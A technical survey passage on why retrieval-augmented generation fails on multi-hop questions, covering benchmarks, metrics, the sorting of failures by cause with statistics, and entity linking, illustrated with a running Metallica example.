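# Why retrieval-augmented generation fails on multi-hop questions: wrong entities, plausible wrong chains and stopping too early

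## How systems answer multi-hop questions from documents and knowledge graphs

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions by giving a language model text or facts from an outside source, such as Wikipedia, a company's files or a database, along with the question. A search component picks the pieces that look most relevant, and the model writes an answer from them. *ConRAG* (Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for using RAG, which are that the model can draw on a collection far too large to fit into its input and that retrieved text makes it less prone to hallucination, meaning fluent statements that are false.

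RAG works best when a single passage holds the answer. Answering a multi-hop question requires two or more linked facts, and often a system cannot look up the later fact until it has found the earlier one.

### Hops, bridge entities and chains

*SHREK* (Syahfaril, Doan and Joshi, 2026) gives this example of a multi-hop question: "The band that composed Seek and Destroy collaborated with what symphony?" The answer is the San Francisco Symphony, which recorded a live album with the heavy metal band Metallica in 1999. Finding it takes two steps, from the song to Metallica and from Metallica to the orchestra. A step from a known entity (a song, a person, a place or anything else with a name) to a new fact or entity is called a hop. Metallica is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that connects one hop to the next.

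The question does not name the bridge entity. The passage about Metallica and the orchestra shares almost no words with the question, so a search for text similar to the question can easily miss it. A system that already had the name "Metallica" would probably find the passage at once.

The same evidence can be written as triples, each made up of an entity, a relation and another entity: (Seek and Destroy, composed by, Metallica) and (Metallica, collaborated with, San Francisco Symphony). A knowledge graph is a collection of such triples. Because the first triple ends with Metallica and the second begins with it, a program can follow the triples from the song to the orchestra. A chain is the sequence of facts or passages offered in support of an answer. In a knowledge graph, researchers also call it a path.

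Datasets for testing these systems include the correct answer to each question, and many also include the evidence for it. Answers and evidence marked as correct are called "gold". For the Metallica question, the gold answer is the San Francisco Symphony, and the gold passages are the one about the song and the one about the band.

Asking for the home concert hall of the symphony that collaborated with the band that composed *Seek and Destroy* takes three hops, and the answer is Louise M. Davies Symphony Hall. Asking which San Francisco neighborhood that hall is in adds a fourth hop, and the answer is Hayes Valley. Each extra hop adds a bridge entity that the system has to find.

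Researchers count hops differently for documents and knowledge graphs. In work on documents, according to *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023), the number of hops is the number of passages a question requires, not the number of inferences. In a knowledge graph, each triple is a hop. The Hayes Valley question needs four triples but perhaps only three passages, because Wikipedia's article on the San Francisco Symphony mentions both the hall and the neighborhood.

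Not all multi-hop questions are chains. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) includes comparisons such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams, where a system can look up the two players in either order. When the researchers sorted 100 of their questions by hand, 42% required finding a bridge entity first.

### The steps from question to answer

Most systems go through the same steps, although some merge two of them or repeat the whole sequence several times.

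The system first matches each name in the question to the one entry it refers to, a step called entity linking. Each matched entry becomes a seed entity, from which a graph search starts. Matching can go wrong because an entity can have several names, called aliases, and different entities can share a name. Wikipedia spells the song's title with an ampersand, which makes "Seek & Destroy" an alias, and the rap group Geto Boys released a song called "Seek and Destroy" in 1989. If the system links the title to the Geto Boys song, it searches for an orchestra that played with the wrong group, and no such orchestra exists. Many document systems do no explicit linking and compare the whole question with each passage, but they can make the same mistake by fetching a passage about the wrong song.

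The system then searches for passages or triples that might help. The search usually returns far more than the model should read, so a scorer ranks the candidates. Some scorers judge each passage alone. Syahfaril and colleagues instead join two passages and score the pair against the question, because the Metallica passage looks irrelevant without the one about the song. A plausible wrong chain can come first in this ranking. For example, the rock band Kiss recorded a live album with the Melbourne Symphony Orchestra in 2003, so a chain through Kiss includes a real collaboration but has nothing to do with *Seek and Destroy*. A passage or chain that resembles the needed one is called a distractor. Some systems also have a verifier, which checks separately from the ranking whether a chain supports the answer.

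The system then has to decide whether it has enough. The test it applies is its stopping rule. In an early stop, the system learns that Metallica composed the song and answers at that point, perhaps with the name of the band or with a guess at an orchestra. A hop limit, the longest chain a system will consider, causes a different failure: with a limit of three hops, a system can reach Davies Symphony Hall but never Hayes Valley, however well it searches. (A round limit caps the number of searches instead.)

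Finally, a language model called the reader writes the answer from the retrieved evidence. The reader can give a wrong answer even when it has all the right passages, or a correct one without them, because it may have learned about Metallica and the orchestra in training.

### Three designs

One way to answer a multi-hop question is to split it into a sequence of simple ones. Talmor and Berant (2018) did this in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, using a web search engine and a reading model to answer the simple questions, then computing the final answer from the partial answers. On their own dataset, this raised the share of questions whose top-ranked answer was correct from 20.8% to 27.5%.

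*PRISM* (Nahid and Rafiei, 2025) uses prompted language models for every part of a similar procedure over documents. A "Question Analyzer" would split the running example into something like "Which band composed Seek and Destroy?" and "With what symphony did that band collaborate?" A "Selector" then keeps only the passages that directly support the sub-questions, and an "Adder" searches the rejected passages for anything still missing. The last two steps repeat up to three times before the reader answers. PRISM starts from the candidate passages that each benchmark supplies, 10 per question in one case and 20 in another, rather than searching a whole library, so its results mainly concern choosing among passages.

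With a knowledge graph, a system can instead follow relations outward from the seed entity. In *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a language model picks out the main entities in the question and the program lists every relation attached to them. The model keeps the most promising relations, the program fetches the entities at the other end, and the model prunes again, keeping at most three paths per round. The model then judges whether those paths are enough to answer the question. If they are not, the program extends each path by one hop, up to a depth of three. If the paths are still inadequate at that depth, the model answers from its own memory. With these settings, a single question can take up to 22 calls to the model.

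The pruning is hard to avoid because some entities have many neighbors. *Knowledge Graph-extended Retrieval Augmented Generation for Question Answering* (2025) describes a graph of films in which the median entity has four triples and the best-connected one has 4,431. Other systems limit the search by listing complete paths up to a fixed length and then ranking them. *S-Path-RAG* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) typically caps paths at three or four hops and keeps 50 to 200 candidates, which it passes to a scorer and a verifier. It repeats the process until the model's confidence passes a threshold or it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

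Graphs differ in where their facts come from. Sun and colleagues search Freebase and Wikidata, two large general-purpose graphs, and Fu and colleagues describe knowledge graphs as stores of human-curated facts. Syahfaril and colleagues had a language model read a collection of passages and write out the triples. Curated graphs have gaps. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the graph lacks the "majority party" relation needed for a question about Australia, so the model combines a triple about the country's prime minister with its own knowledge of his party. Extracted graphs can cover any collection of text, but they contain the extractor's mistakes. The extractor sometimes produces a long phrase such as "goal bringing comparison to diego maradona" instead of a name, and a search for Maradona can miss it. Extraction also requires a model to process a lot of text. Bänziger and colleagues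 skip relations and only link documents that mention the same entity, which reduces the text a model must process to build the graph by a factor of up to about thirty.

Document-based and graph-based methods also overlap. Syahfaril and colleagues use their graph only to find passages, and the reader model receives only the original text of the five best passages.

In the third design, a language model works as an agent and chooses its own searches. You, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *AgenticRAGTracer*, tested 13 models in a setup where each model alternates between reasoning in writing and calling a search tool. The agent picks the search terms and the number of passages to fetch, and it stops when it writes an answer. GPT-4o fetched between one and two passages per search on average, while Grok-3 fetched about five. On the running example, an agent might search for the song, read that it is by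 Metallica, and then search for Metallica and symphony orchestras. If its first search returned the Geto Boys, it could notice the mismatch and try again, which a system with a fixed sequence of steps cannot do, but it might also miss the mismatch.

### Why longer chains fail more often

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) shows how difficulty grows with the number of hops by assuming that a system gets each hop right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of completing all k hops is then at most pᵏ. A system that gets 90% of hops right would complete 81% of two-hop chains, 73% of three-hop chains and 66% of four-hop chains.

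| Success at each hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |

To complete 90% of four-hop chains, a system must get about 97.4% of individual hops right. A component that looks good on simple questions may therefore be inadequate for long ones.

The hops are not independent. The search for an orchestra starts from whatever band the system found, so an early error spoils the later hops. The multiplication still holds if each factor is the chance of getting a hop right given that all the earlier ones were right, but those chances can differ between hops, and they are not the same as a success rate averaged over all questions. A system that checks its evidence and searches again can sometimes replace a wrong bridge entity, so it succeeds more often than its first attempts would suggest. The formula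 is best read as a reason to expect more failures as chains get longer, which You and colleagues observed in every model they tested.

A system can also skip hops. If a collection mentions only one orchestra that ever played with a rock band, a system can answer "collaborated with what symphony?" without knowing who composed *Seek and Destroy*. Trivedi and colleagues call the chance of success by such a shortcut r, and point out that r does not shrink as the question gets longer. If a system gets each hop right with probability p = 0.9, a shortcut on a four-hop question is more accurate than answering every hop when it works more than 66% of the time. A benchmark full of questions with such shortcuts would be a poor test of multi-hop ability.

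### The benchmarks

Most published results come from six benchmarks, three with documents as evidence and three with knowledge graphs.

| Benchmark | Evidence | Hops | Where the questions come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia paragraphs | 2 | Crowd workers wrote them from pairs of paragraphs |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Wikipedia and Wikidata | 2–4 | Templates and logical rules |
| MuSiQue | Wikipedia paragraphs | 2–4 | Researchers combined single-hop questions |
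| WebQSP | Freebase | Up to 2 | An earlier collection of web questions |
| CWQ (ComplexWebQuestions) | Freebase | Up to 4 | Extensions of WebQSP questions |
| MetaQA | A graph about films | 1–3 | Templates for the longer questions |

HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions, each labeled with its answer and the sentences that support it. In the "distractor" setting, a system receives the two paragraphs that contain the evidence, mixed with eight others that share vocabulary with the question. In the "full wiki" setting, which is much closer to real use, it must find the evidence among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

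The 2WikiMultihopQA dataset, introduced in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), includes the reasoning path behind each answer, so researchers can check a system's reasoning as well as its answer. Papers report the dataset's hop count differently. *Locate Then Ask* (2022) gives two to four hops, with the evidence spread over two to four paragraphs, while Syahfaril and colleagues list all 1,000 of their test questions from it as two-hop. Comparing results by hop count across papers therefore requires care.

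MuSiQue, with about 25,000 questions, has the strictest controls against shortcuts of the three. It joins two single-hop questions only when the answer to one appears in the other, and discards the pair if a strong model can still answer the second question with that answer blanked out.

*UniKGQA* (2022) gives the hop ranges in the table for the knowledge-graph benchmarks. It also notes that MetaQA is now easy, because its more than 400,000 questions provide so much training data that all the methods compared scored very high. MetaQA's variety is limited too: *Variational Reasoning for Question Answering with Knowledge Graph* (2017), which introduced it, lists 21 types of two-hop question and 15 types of three-hop question. CWQ is the most useful graph benchmark for studying long chains.

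You et al. object that models can often answer the multi-hop questions in the document benchmarks from memory, or in fewer steps than the label implies. They also found cases where the supplied documents do not explicitly link one hop to the next. Their own benchmark has 1,305 human-checked questions of two to four hops, each with its intermediate questions. They removed questions that a model could answer without searching. The benchmark is much smaller than the others and has only 84 four-hop questions that form a chain.

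### The measures

Exact match is the share of questions for which the system's answer is the same as a gold answer, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. So "San Francisco Symphony Orchestra" gets no credit if the gold answer is "San Francisco Symphony".

F1 gives partial credit by combining precision (the share of words in the system's answer that also occur in the gold answer) and recall (the share of the gold answer's words that the system produced). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). In the same example, precision is 3/4 and recall is 1, so F1 is about 0.86. The wrong answer "Melbourne Symphony Orchestra" shares the word "symphony" with the gold answer and scores 0.33, so a modest average F1 can include credit for wrong answers. On graph benchmarks, where a question may have several correct entities, F1 usually compares sets of entities instead of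 words.

Hit@1, also written Hits@1, is the share of questions for which the system's top answer is correct. It is the standard measure on graph benchmarks, and Sun and colleagues use it as another name for exact-match accuracy. When a question has several correct answers, a system needs only one of them to score a hit.

Recall at k measures retrieval, not answer quality. It is the share of gold passages that appear among the first k retrieved. A system that finds the *Seek and Destroy* passage but misses the Metallica passage in its top five has a Recall@5 of 50%, even though it lacks a passage needed to complete the chain.

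Retrieval scores can also be a poor guide to answer scores. Syahfaril and colleagues' system scored below HippoRAG 2, an established graph-based retriever, by 13.2 points of Recall@5 on Natural Questions (mostly single-passage questions), 9.8 on MuSiQue and 9.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Its F1 was lower by 0.6, 3.5 and 9.7 points respectively. The researchers suggest that on Natural Questions the reader model can often answer without the gold passage. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the missing passages were second hops.

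## Sorting wrong answers by cause

An accuracy score shows how many questions a system got wrong but not why. To find out, researchers take a sample of wrong answers, read what the system did on each one, and label each failure with a cause. The counts suggest which component to work on first, but they can mislead because they depend on how the researchers drew the sample, defined the labels, and handled failures with more than one fault.

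### A table of 200 failures

Fu and colleagues sorted 200 failures of their knowledge-graph system, S-Path-RAG, on WebQSP and CWQ into four classes and published the counts. The intervals in the last column come from the calculation in the next subsection, not from their paper.

| Class | Cause given | Fixable? | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-link drift | Ambiguous or incomplete aliases | Yes | 34% | 27–41% |
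| Path over-scoring | Plausible but incorrect chains | Yes | 28% | 22–34% |
| Premature termination | Over-confident stopping rule | Yes | 22% | 16–28% |
| Excessive path length | Chain longer than the four-hop limit | No | 16% | 11–21% |

In the running example, linking "Seek and Destroy" to the Geto Boys song would be entity-link drift, and giving the top rank to the chain through Kiss would be path over-scoring. Answering "Metallica" would be premature termination.

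Fu and colleagues conclude that most of the failures, 84% of the sample by their count, are repairable implementation errors. They do not describe how they chose the 200 cases, how many came from each dataset, who labeled them, whether a second person checked the labels, or how they handled failures that fit two classes. They acknowledge in the table's caption that the "fixable" column is an estimate. To test it, they would need to repair one fault, rerun the same questions and count how many answers became correct, but they report no such test.

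What "fixable" means also depends on which version of the system produced the failures. S-Path-RAG already keeps several candidate entities for each name, uses a verifier to lower the weight of unsupported paths, and stops early only when the model's confidence passes a threshold. If the 200 failures come from the full system, they happened despite these safeguards, and fixing them would take something more. If they come from a version with some parts switched off, the full system may already fix many of them. Fu and colleagues do not say which version they used. They report separate results for a variant that runs three rounds, and they give two different F1 scores, 75.2 and 78.2, for the full system on CWQ's validation questions.

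The paper's other results allow a rough check on the shares. On CWQ, the search retrieved at least one gold path for 95.7% of questions, and the system's top answer was correct for 77.9%. So at most 4.3% of questions, or about 19% of the 22.1% that failed, can have failed because the search found no gold path. On WebQSP, where coverage was the same and 88.9% of top answers were correct, the maximum is about 39% of failures. But entity-link drift and excessive path length, which would both normally keep the gold path out of the candidates, make up 50% of the table, more than either maximum.

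There are ways to reconcile these numbers. The system may have kept the right entity as a second candidate but given it too little weight, which would make some "entity-link drift" a ranking error. Some questions also need more than one gold path, so finding one is not enough. The class for excessive path length is harder to explain, since Fu and colleagues describe both datasets as needing at most four hops.

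The four shares add up to 100%, so there is no separate class for a reader that had the right path but answered wrongly, a fact missing from the graph, or a wrong gold answer. Such cases either never occurred among the 200 or went into one of the other classes. The paper's example of a successful correction suggests that they do occur. The question is which screenwriter of the film *Argo* was born in a city that hosted the 1976 Summer Olympics. The system first answers Boston, looks for evidence that Boston hosted the games, finds none, and switches to New York City, and its confidence rises from 0.51 to 0.83. Fu and colleagues count this answer as correct, although Montreal hosted the games and the answer should be a person.

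### What 200 cases can establish

Even with perfect labels, a sample of 200 gives only approximate shares. If a class makes up a share p of a random sample of n failures, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). For entity-link drift, with a share of 34%, this is √(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 200), or about 3.4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 6.6 points, in each direction, so the true share could plausibly be from 27% to 41%.

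The gap between entity-link drift and path over-scoring is 6 points, about one standard error. Both shares come from the same 200 cases, and a case in one class cannot be in the other, so the standard error of the gap is √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) ÷ n), or about 5.6 points. If the two classes were equally common among all the system's failures, a gap at least this wide would still appear in more than a quarter of samples of this size. The table is therefore not enough to conclude that linking errors are more common than ranking errors. With the same shares, the gap would reach the usual 95% threshold only with a sample of about 660 failures.

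Three of the six pairwise differences between causes exceed two standard errors. Entity-link drift is more common than premature termination by 12 points and excessive path length by 18 points, and path over-scoring is more common than excessive path length by 12 points. A team could use these results to postpone work on the hop limit, but not to choose between work on linking and work on ranking.

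These intervals account only for random sampling error. The uncertainty is larger if Fu and colleagues picked cases that were easy to explain, or if a second annotator would have labeled the cases differently. Moving 20 of the 200 cases from one class to another would change the shares of those two classes by 10 percentage points each.

### Failures with more than one fault

A system can link the wrong entity and also stop too early on the same question. Suppose that in 100 failures, 30 began from the wrong entity and 40 stopped too early, including 20 that had both faults. An annotator who gives each failure one label and checks for linking errors first will report 30% linking and 20% stopping. One who checks for early stopping first will report 10% linking and 40% stopping. The order of checking can therefore change which fault looks more common and which repair seems more urgent.

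Wan, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *π-CoT*, counted both ways and found a large difference. Their system translates a question into a query in Prolog, a logic programming language. It answers one single-hop part at a time from Wikipedia passages and stores each answer as a fact for the next part. They tested it on 500 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. For each wrong answer, they checked a fixed list of faults in order and recorded the first that applied.

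Extraction failure, where the search finds the gold passage but the system doesn't extract the needed fact, was the first cause of only one of the 253 wrong answers on 2WikiMultihopQA (0.4%). When Wan and colleagues looked for this fault in every wrong answer, whatever else had gone wrong, they found it in 36.4%, or about 92 cases. The first-cause figures alone would therefore suggest that extraction almost never fails.

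The order of the list also matters because it hides some search failures. "Predicate existence error", which means that the program has no stored fact to match part of the query, comes before "no gold passage retrieved", but the program often lacks the fact because the search missed the passage. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, this error was more than four times as likely when the search had missed the gold passages. In Wan and colleagues' separate retrieval counts, the search found no gold passage for 116 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA. The system still answered 25 of them correctly, which leaves 91 wrong answers, but only 23 wrong answers have the label "no gold passage retrieved".

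A fixed order can also distort a comparison between two systems. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, ran an agent on 1,000 MuSiQue questions, with and without a checklist of the sub-questions it still had to answer. Each wrong answer received one of four labels, checked in this order:

1. Judge error: a text comparison accepts the answer but the language model that grades it does not.
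2. Gave up: the agent declines to answer.
3. Reasoning error: the agent had every gold passage and still answered wrongly.
4. Missing evidence: the agent never retrieved a gold passage.

For the agent with the checklist, "reasoning error" also covers cases where the agent ticked off a sub-question before it had the evidence. The baseline agent, which has no checklist, leaves no record of when it considers a sub-question answered, so the same mistake usually counts as missing evidence. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they may therefore undercount the baseline's premature answers.

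When the agent had the checklist, missing evidence fell from 382 of 551 wrong answers to 234 of 533. Reasoning errors rose from 9% to 26%, or from about 50 cases to about 139, but some of the 139 also lacked a gold passage. If the number of wrong answers with complete evidence had stayed at 50, the other 89 would also count as missing evidence. The total for missing evidence would then be 323, a drop of 59 instead of 148.

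Labeling each wrong answer by its first cause gives shares that add up to 100% and shows where the system first went wrong. Overlapping labels show how many failures a repair to one component could affect. A paper that reports only first causes should at least publish the order in which causes were checked.

### Other ways to divide failures

Researchers were already sorting failures by cause before 2025. Sun and colleagues did this for Think-on-Graph, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) did it in *KnowledgeNavigator* for a similar graph system. That system chose the wrong relation in 6 of 100 sampled failures on MetaQA's two-hop questions and in 95 of 100 on its three-hop questions.

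Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, sort model responses into seven categories based on the hops each model took. They gave six models the documents along with the questions, so the categories cover reasoning but not search. For each response, they counted the distinct documents the model used, compared this with the gold number, and checked whether each hop was correct. A model can take the right number of hops, with all or only some of them correct. It can take too few, again with all or only some correct. It can take too many, with the irrelevant hops either mixed in early or added at the end. It can also misread the question.

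Annotators give each answer two yes-or-no marks alongside its category. "Coverage" records whether the model used every document it needed. "Overthinking" records whether it brought in details that did not advance the chain, or checked the same entity or relation more than twice. Because these marks are separate from the category, an annotator can record both "wrong hop" and "rambling" when both apply.

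Yadav and colleagues arrived at this scheme on their third attempt. They began with four labels (effective, underthinking, overthinking and faulty), but annotators could not reliably tell concise reasoning from underthinking, and "faulty" became a catch-all. Some of the ten categories in the second version overlapped. Agreement between annotators rose substantially once the researchers had defined a hop precisely and separated extra hops from repetition. Fu and colleagues' four classes may need similar testing, since "ambiguous aliases" and "plausible but incorrect chains" can easily describe the same failure.

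Yadav and colleagues also labeled correct answers, which most failure analyses skip. On MuSiQue, DeepSeek-R1 answered very accurately, but far fewer of its responses followed a fully correct chain. A fault that is common among wrong answers may be just as common among right ones, in which case it probably isn't what makes the answers wrong.

In *STRESSEVAL*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) separate missing facts from bad reasoning, a distinction the S-Path-RAG table does not make. They collect a model's failures to write new test questions with the same difficulty. For knowledge graphs, they list three kinds of missing knowledge (an entity, an attribute, or a relation that would connect two triples) and seven kinds of reasoning error.

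What Fu and colleagues call path over-scoring splits into two of the reasoning errors. In "path confusion", a shorter or more prominent path connects the same entities, and the model takes it although it does not fit the question. In "multi-hop composition failure", the model skips a hop, adds one, puts them in the wrong order or fills in the wrong bridge entity. Suppose a graph had a triple linking *Seek and Destroy* directly to an orchestra that once performed it. Answering with that orchestra would be path confusion, while going through Kiss would be a composition failure. The two errors need different remedies. Checking the relation against the question would catch the first, but not the second, because Kiss did collaborate with its orchestra. To catch that error, the system would have to check who composed the song.

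Chen and colleagues use the language model GPT-5.2 to assign the labels. For questions about text, the model first reconstructs a "plausible" reasoning trace that leads to the wrong answer, then uses that trace to diagnose the error. The label may therefore describe a mistake that could have produced the answer rather than the one that did. Human annotators found that 93.8% of the new test questions they sampled had the intended difficulty, but this is weak evidence that the labels explain the original failures.

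Yadav and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini as an annotator, using the same guidelines they gave their human annotators. It worked about 20 times faster, and its agreement with the humans ranged from 46.6% to 92.6%, depending on the dataset and on which model's answers it was labeling. Averaged over the six models, agreement was about 85% on 2WikiMultihopQA, 70% on HotpotQA and 65% on MuSiQue, so automatic labels are less reliable on the harder datasets.

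### A labeling procedure

A sound analysis starts with one fixed version of the system and a complete log. The log should include the entities the system matched and its confidence in them, every search query, the candidates before and after ranking, the verifier's decisions, where the system stopped, and the evidence passed to the reader model. The researchers then draw wrong answers at random from each dataset and report the results for each dataset separately.

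Annotators should confirm that an answer is wrong before looking for a cause. In the π-CoT analysis, 14.2% of all HotpotQA questions, about a quarter of the supposed errors, were answered correctly but in a different form from the gold answer, such as "Alachua County" instead of "Alachua". These cases need their own class, as do wrong gold answers and ambiguous questions.

For the remaining failures, each annotator writes out the gold chain and reads the log up to the first step that departs from it. The fault at that step is the main label: the wrong seed entity, a lost or wrong bridge entity, a fact missing from the collection, a search that missed available evidence, a ranking error, an early stop, a chain beyond the hop limit, or a reader error. The annotator then reads the rest of the log and marks every later fault.

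Later steps should be judged by the information the system had at the time. If it has wrongly chosen Kiss, a search that finds the Melbourne Symphony Orchestra has worked correctly, and marking it as a search failure would count the same mistake twice.

A chain that differs from the gold chain is not always wrong. Of the 25 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA that π-CoT answered correctly without any gold passage, 24 had the answer in passages from other articles. Annotators should accept a different chain if it supports the answer.

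Two people should label every case separately before they discuss any of them. They will sometimes agree by chance, so raw agreement overstates how well they did. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If both used the four classes in the proportions that Fu and colleagues report, pₑ would be 0.34² + 0.28² + 0.22² + 0.16², or about 0.27, and agreement on 70% of cases would give a kappa of 0.59. Labeling 200 failures would take the two people about 27 hours in total, based on Yadav and colleagues' figure of about four minutes per MuSiQue response.

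The report should give the count for each cause, with confidence intervals, and the agreement between annotators. It should give the share of wrong answers due to each cause in two ways, first counting only the earliest cause in each answer and then counting every cause present. It should also give the rate of each fault in a sample of correct answers.

Teams can use labels like these to estimate the most accuracy a repair could add. If entity-link drift caused 34% of failures on CWQ, where 22.1% of answers were wrong, a perfect fix would add at most 7.5 percentage points. The real gain is usually smaller, because an answer may still be wrong for a second reason after the first fault is fixed. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the checklist cut the number of cases labeled "missing evidence" by 148, but total wrong answers fell by only 18.

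### Trying it on one question

Wei and colleagues illustrate a lost bridge entity with the question "Who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper The North Star?" Their gold chain runs from the newspaper to Frederick Douglass to his wife, Helen Pitts Douglass. An agent searches for the newspaper, its publisher and the marriage all at once. It settles on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and uses its remaining searches on Nell's marriage.

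Under the procedure above, the seed entity is correct, and the first departure is choosing Nell as the bridge entity. The other schemes would probably label the failure as follows.

| Scheme | Likely label |
|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Path over-scoring |
| Wan and colleagues | Predicate existence error, if the search finds no wife for Nell |
| Yadav and colleagues | Right number of hops, only some correct |
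| Chen and colleagues | Multi-hop composition failure |
| Wei and colleagues, agent without the checklist | Missing evidence |
| Wei and colleagues, agent with the checklist | Reasoning error, if it had ticked off the publisher |

All of these labels assume that the agent was wrong, but it may not have been. Douglass married Anna Murray in 1838 and Helen Pitts in 1884. He founded the newspaper in 1847, when Anna was his wife. "Anna Murray" is therefore at least as defensible as the gold answer, but exact match would score it as zero.

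The chain through Nell may also be defensible. Some accounts of the newspaper's early days name Nell as its publisher and Douglass as its editor, so an annotator would have to check the masthead before marking the chain wrong. If Nell was the publisher, the question has at least three reasonable answers and belongs in the class for ambiguous questions. The annotator should still record that the agent tried to find the publisher and the marriage in a single search, because combining them could make it miss the bridge entity on a question with only one answer.

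## Matching names in the question to the right entities

A graph search follows relations outward from its seed entities, so a wrong seed usually spoils every later hop. Fu and colleagues attributed 34% of their sampled failures to this step. Other researchers have measured how often the right seed is missing, and some have deliberately inserted wrong seeds to measure the loss in accuracy.

### From a name to a seed entity

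Pons, Bilalli and Queralt (2025), in *Knowledge Graphs for Enhancing Large Language Models in Entity Disambiguation*, divide entity linking into three steps: detecting the names in the text, listing candidate entities for each name, and picking one. A graph search also requires choosing whether to start from the top candidate alone or from several.

Names can be hard to detect because titles are often made of ordinary words. Syahfaril and colleagues first tried spaCy, a standard language-processing library, but it missed the titles of songs, albums and films. They switched to prompting GPT-4o-mini, which should return "Seek and Destroy" for the running example. "The band" and "what symphony" describe entities that the search still has to find, so they don't count as names.

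To list candidates, a system can look the name up in a table of aliases, or it can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. An alias table can only match names that someone has recorded. Embeddings can match unrecorded names, but they also bring back entities that are merely similar. Syahfaril and colleagues combine embeddings with spelling and score each entity in the graph as follows:

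score = min(1, 0.5 × embedding similarity + 0.5 × character overlap + bonus)

Character overlap is the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both names, divided by the length of the longer name. The bonus is 0.3 if the entity's name contains the whole name from the question, and 0 otherwise. The bonus helps match short forms such as "Nasir Zaidi" for "Syed Mohammad Nasir Zaidi", where only 11 of the 25 characters match, an overlap of 0.44. If the embedding similarity were 0.7, the score would be 0.57 without the bonus and 0.87 with it.

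The formula compares only the two names and ignores the rest of the question, including the clue about a symphony. Suppose a graph lists Metallica's song as "Seek & Destroy" and the Geto Boys' as "Seek and Destroy". The Geto Boys' title exactly matches the name in the question and scores 1. Metallica's title shares 13 of 16 characters, so with an embedding similarity of 0.95 it would score 0.88, and the wrong song would rank first.

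Other methods use the surrounding text to choose among the candidates. *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking* (Hou, Zhang and Meng, 2025) presents DeepEL, a system that uses a language model throughout. The model first describes what each name seems to refer to. An embedding-based search then retrieves ten candidates using the original text and ten using the description, and DeepEL merges them into a list of at most ten. The model picks one by number, or zero if none fits. Finally, it rereads the text with all its choices filled in, rejects any that do not fit with the others, and chooses again once.

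DeepEL had an average F1 of 0.825 on ten entity-linking datasets, against 0.799 for ChatEL, an earlier method that also uses a language model. Removing the descriptions lowered DeepEL's score to 0.799, and removing the final check lowered it to 0.815, so the descriptions helped more. At least one older, specialized linker beat DeepEL on each of the four datasets closest to those linkers' training data. None of these tests involved answering questions, so we can't tell from them how many multi-hop answers better linking would correct.

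Pons and colleagues narrow the list of candidates by type. The model first predicts whether a name refers to, say, a person, a place or an organization, then selects from the remaining candidates. In a sentence about a basketball series in Phoenix, the same model without the type step selected the Phoenix Suns instead of the city because it gave too much weight to the sentence's topic. Adding the type step corrected this error.

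A model cannot choose an entity that is missing from its list of candidates. In experiments by Pons and colleagues, missing candidates limited the best possible F1 to between 80% and 94%, depending on the dataset. A longer or better list can raise that limit, but a better model cannot.

A system can also postpone the choice. Syahfaril and colleagues keep the five best matches for each name, up to ten seeds in total. Both versions of "Seek and Destroy" could then become seeds, and the system could use later evidence to choose between them, because only Metallica's song leads to an orchestra. However, this makes the search larger and brings in more irrelevant passages.

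### Four linking errors

| Error | Example | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The system misses the name | It does not recognize a song title as a name | No seed for that name |
| It chooses the wrong namesake | The Geto Boys song instead of Metallica's | The right entity is a candidate but ranks lower |
| The graph lacks the alias | The question has "Natara River", the graph has "Natara" | The right entity is in the graph but not among the candidates |
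| The entity is too broad or too narrow | Sony Music instead of Sony | The chosen entity contains the right one or is part of it |

*CypherBench* (Feng, Papicchio and Rahman, 2024) tests whether language models can translate questions into Cypher, a query language for graphs. Its questions use the graph's own entity names to avoid problems matching names to entities, but GPT-4o added a word to one name and wrote a query for "Natara River". The graph has no river with that name, so the query could not find the right one.

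Hou and colleagues sort DeepEL's errors differently. Their four types are a wrong gold label, an entity that is too broad, an entity that is too narrow, and no answer even though the right candidate was on the list. They report that the last three are about equally common but give no counts. In one case the model linked "Moscow" to Russia, and in another it linked "Volvo" to Volvo Cars. They trace such errors to the description step, even though that step improved the average score. When the model described Sony, it focused on the company's musicians, which pushed it toward Sony Music.

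Hou and colleagues give examples of gold labels they consider wrong. One dataset labels a mention of Apple Inc. as Steve Jobs, which is clearly a mistake. They also object to a label that links "Stefani" to Lady Gaga, and prefer Gwen Stefani. But Lady Gaga's given name is Stefani, so the label could be right.

Matching a name to an entity that is slightly too narrow does less harm than matching it to an unrelated namesake. A graph will often link Sony Music to its parent company, so a search that starts there could reach Sony with one extra hop, but a search that starts from the wrong song has no such route to the right one.

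### Merged and split entities

Even matching a name in the question perfectly to an entity in the graph will not help if entities are mixed up in the graph itself. This is a particular risk in graphs that a program builds from text, because the program has to decide when two names refer to the same thing.

The simplest rule is to merge names that match exactly. *GRADE* (Lee, Kwon and Jin, 2025) started with this rule when building graphs from news articles to generate test questions. The rule can fail in two opposite ways.

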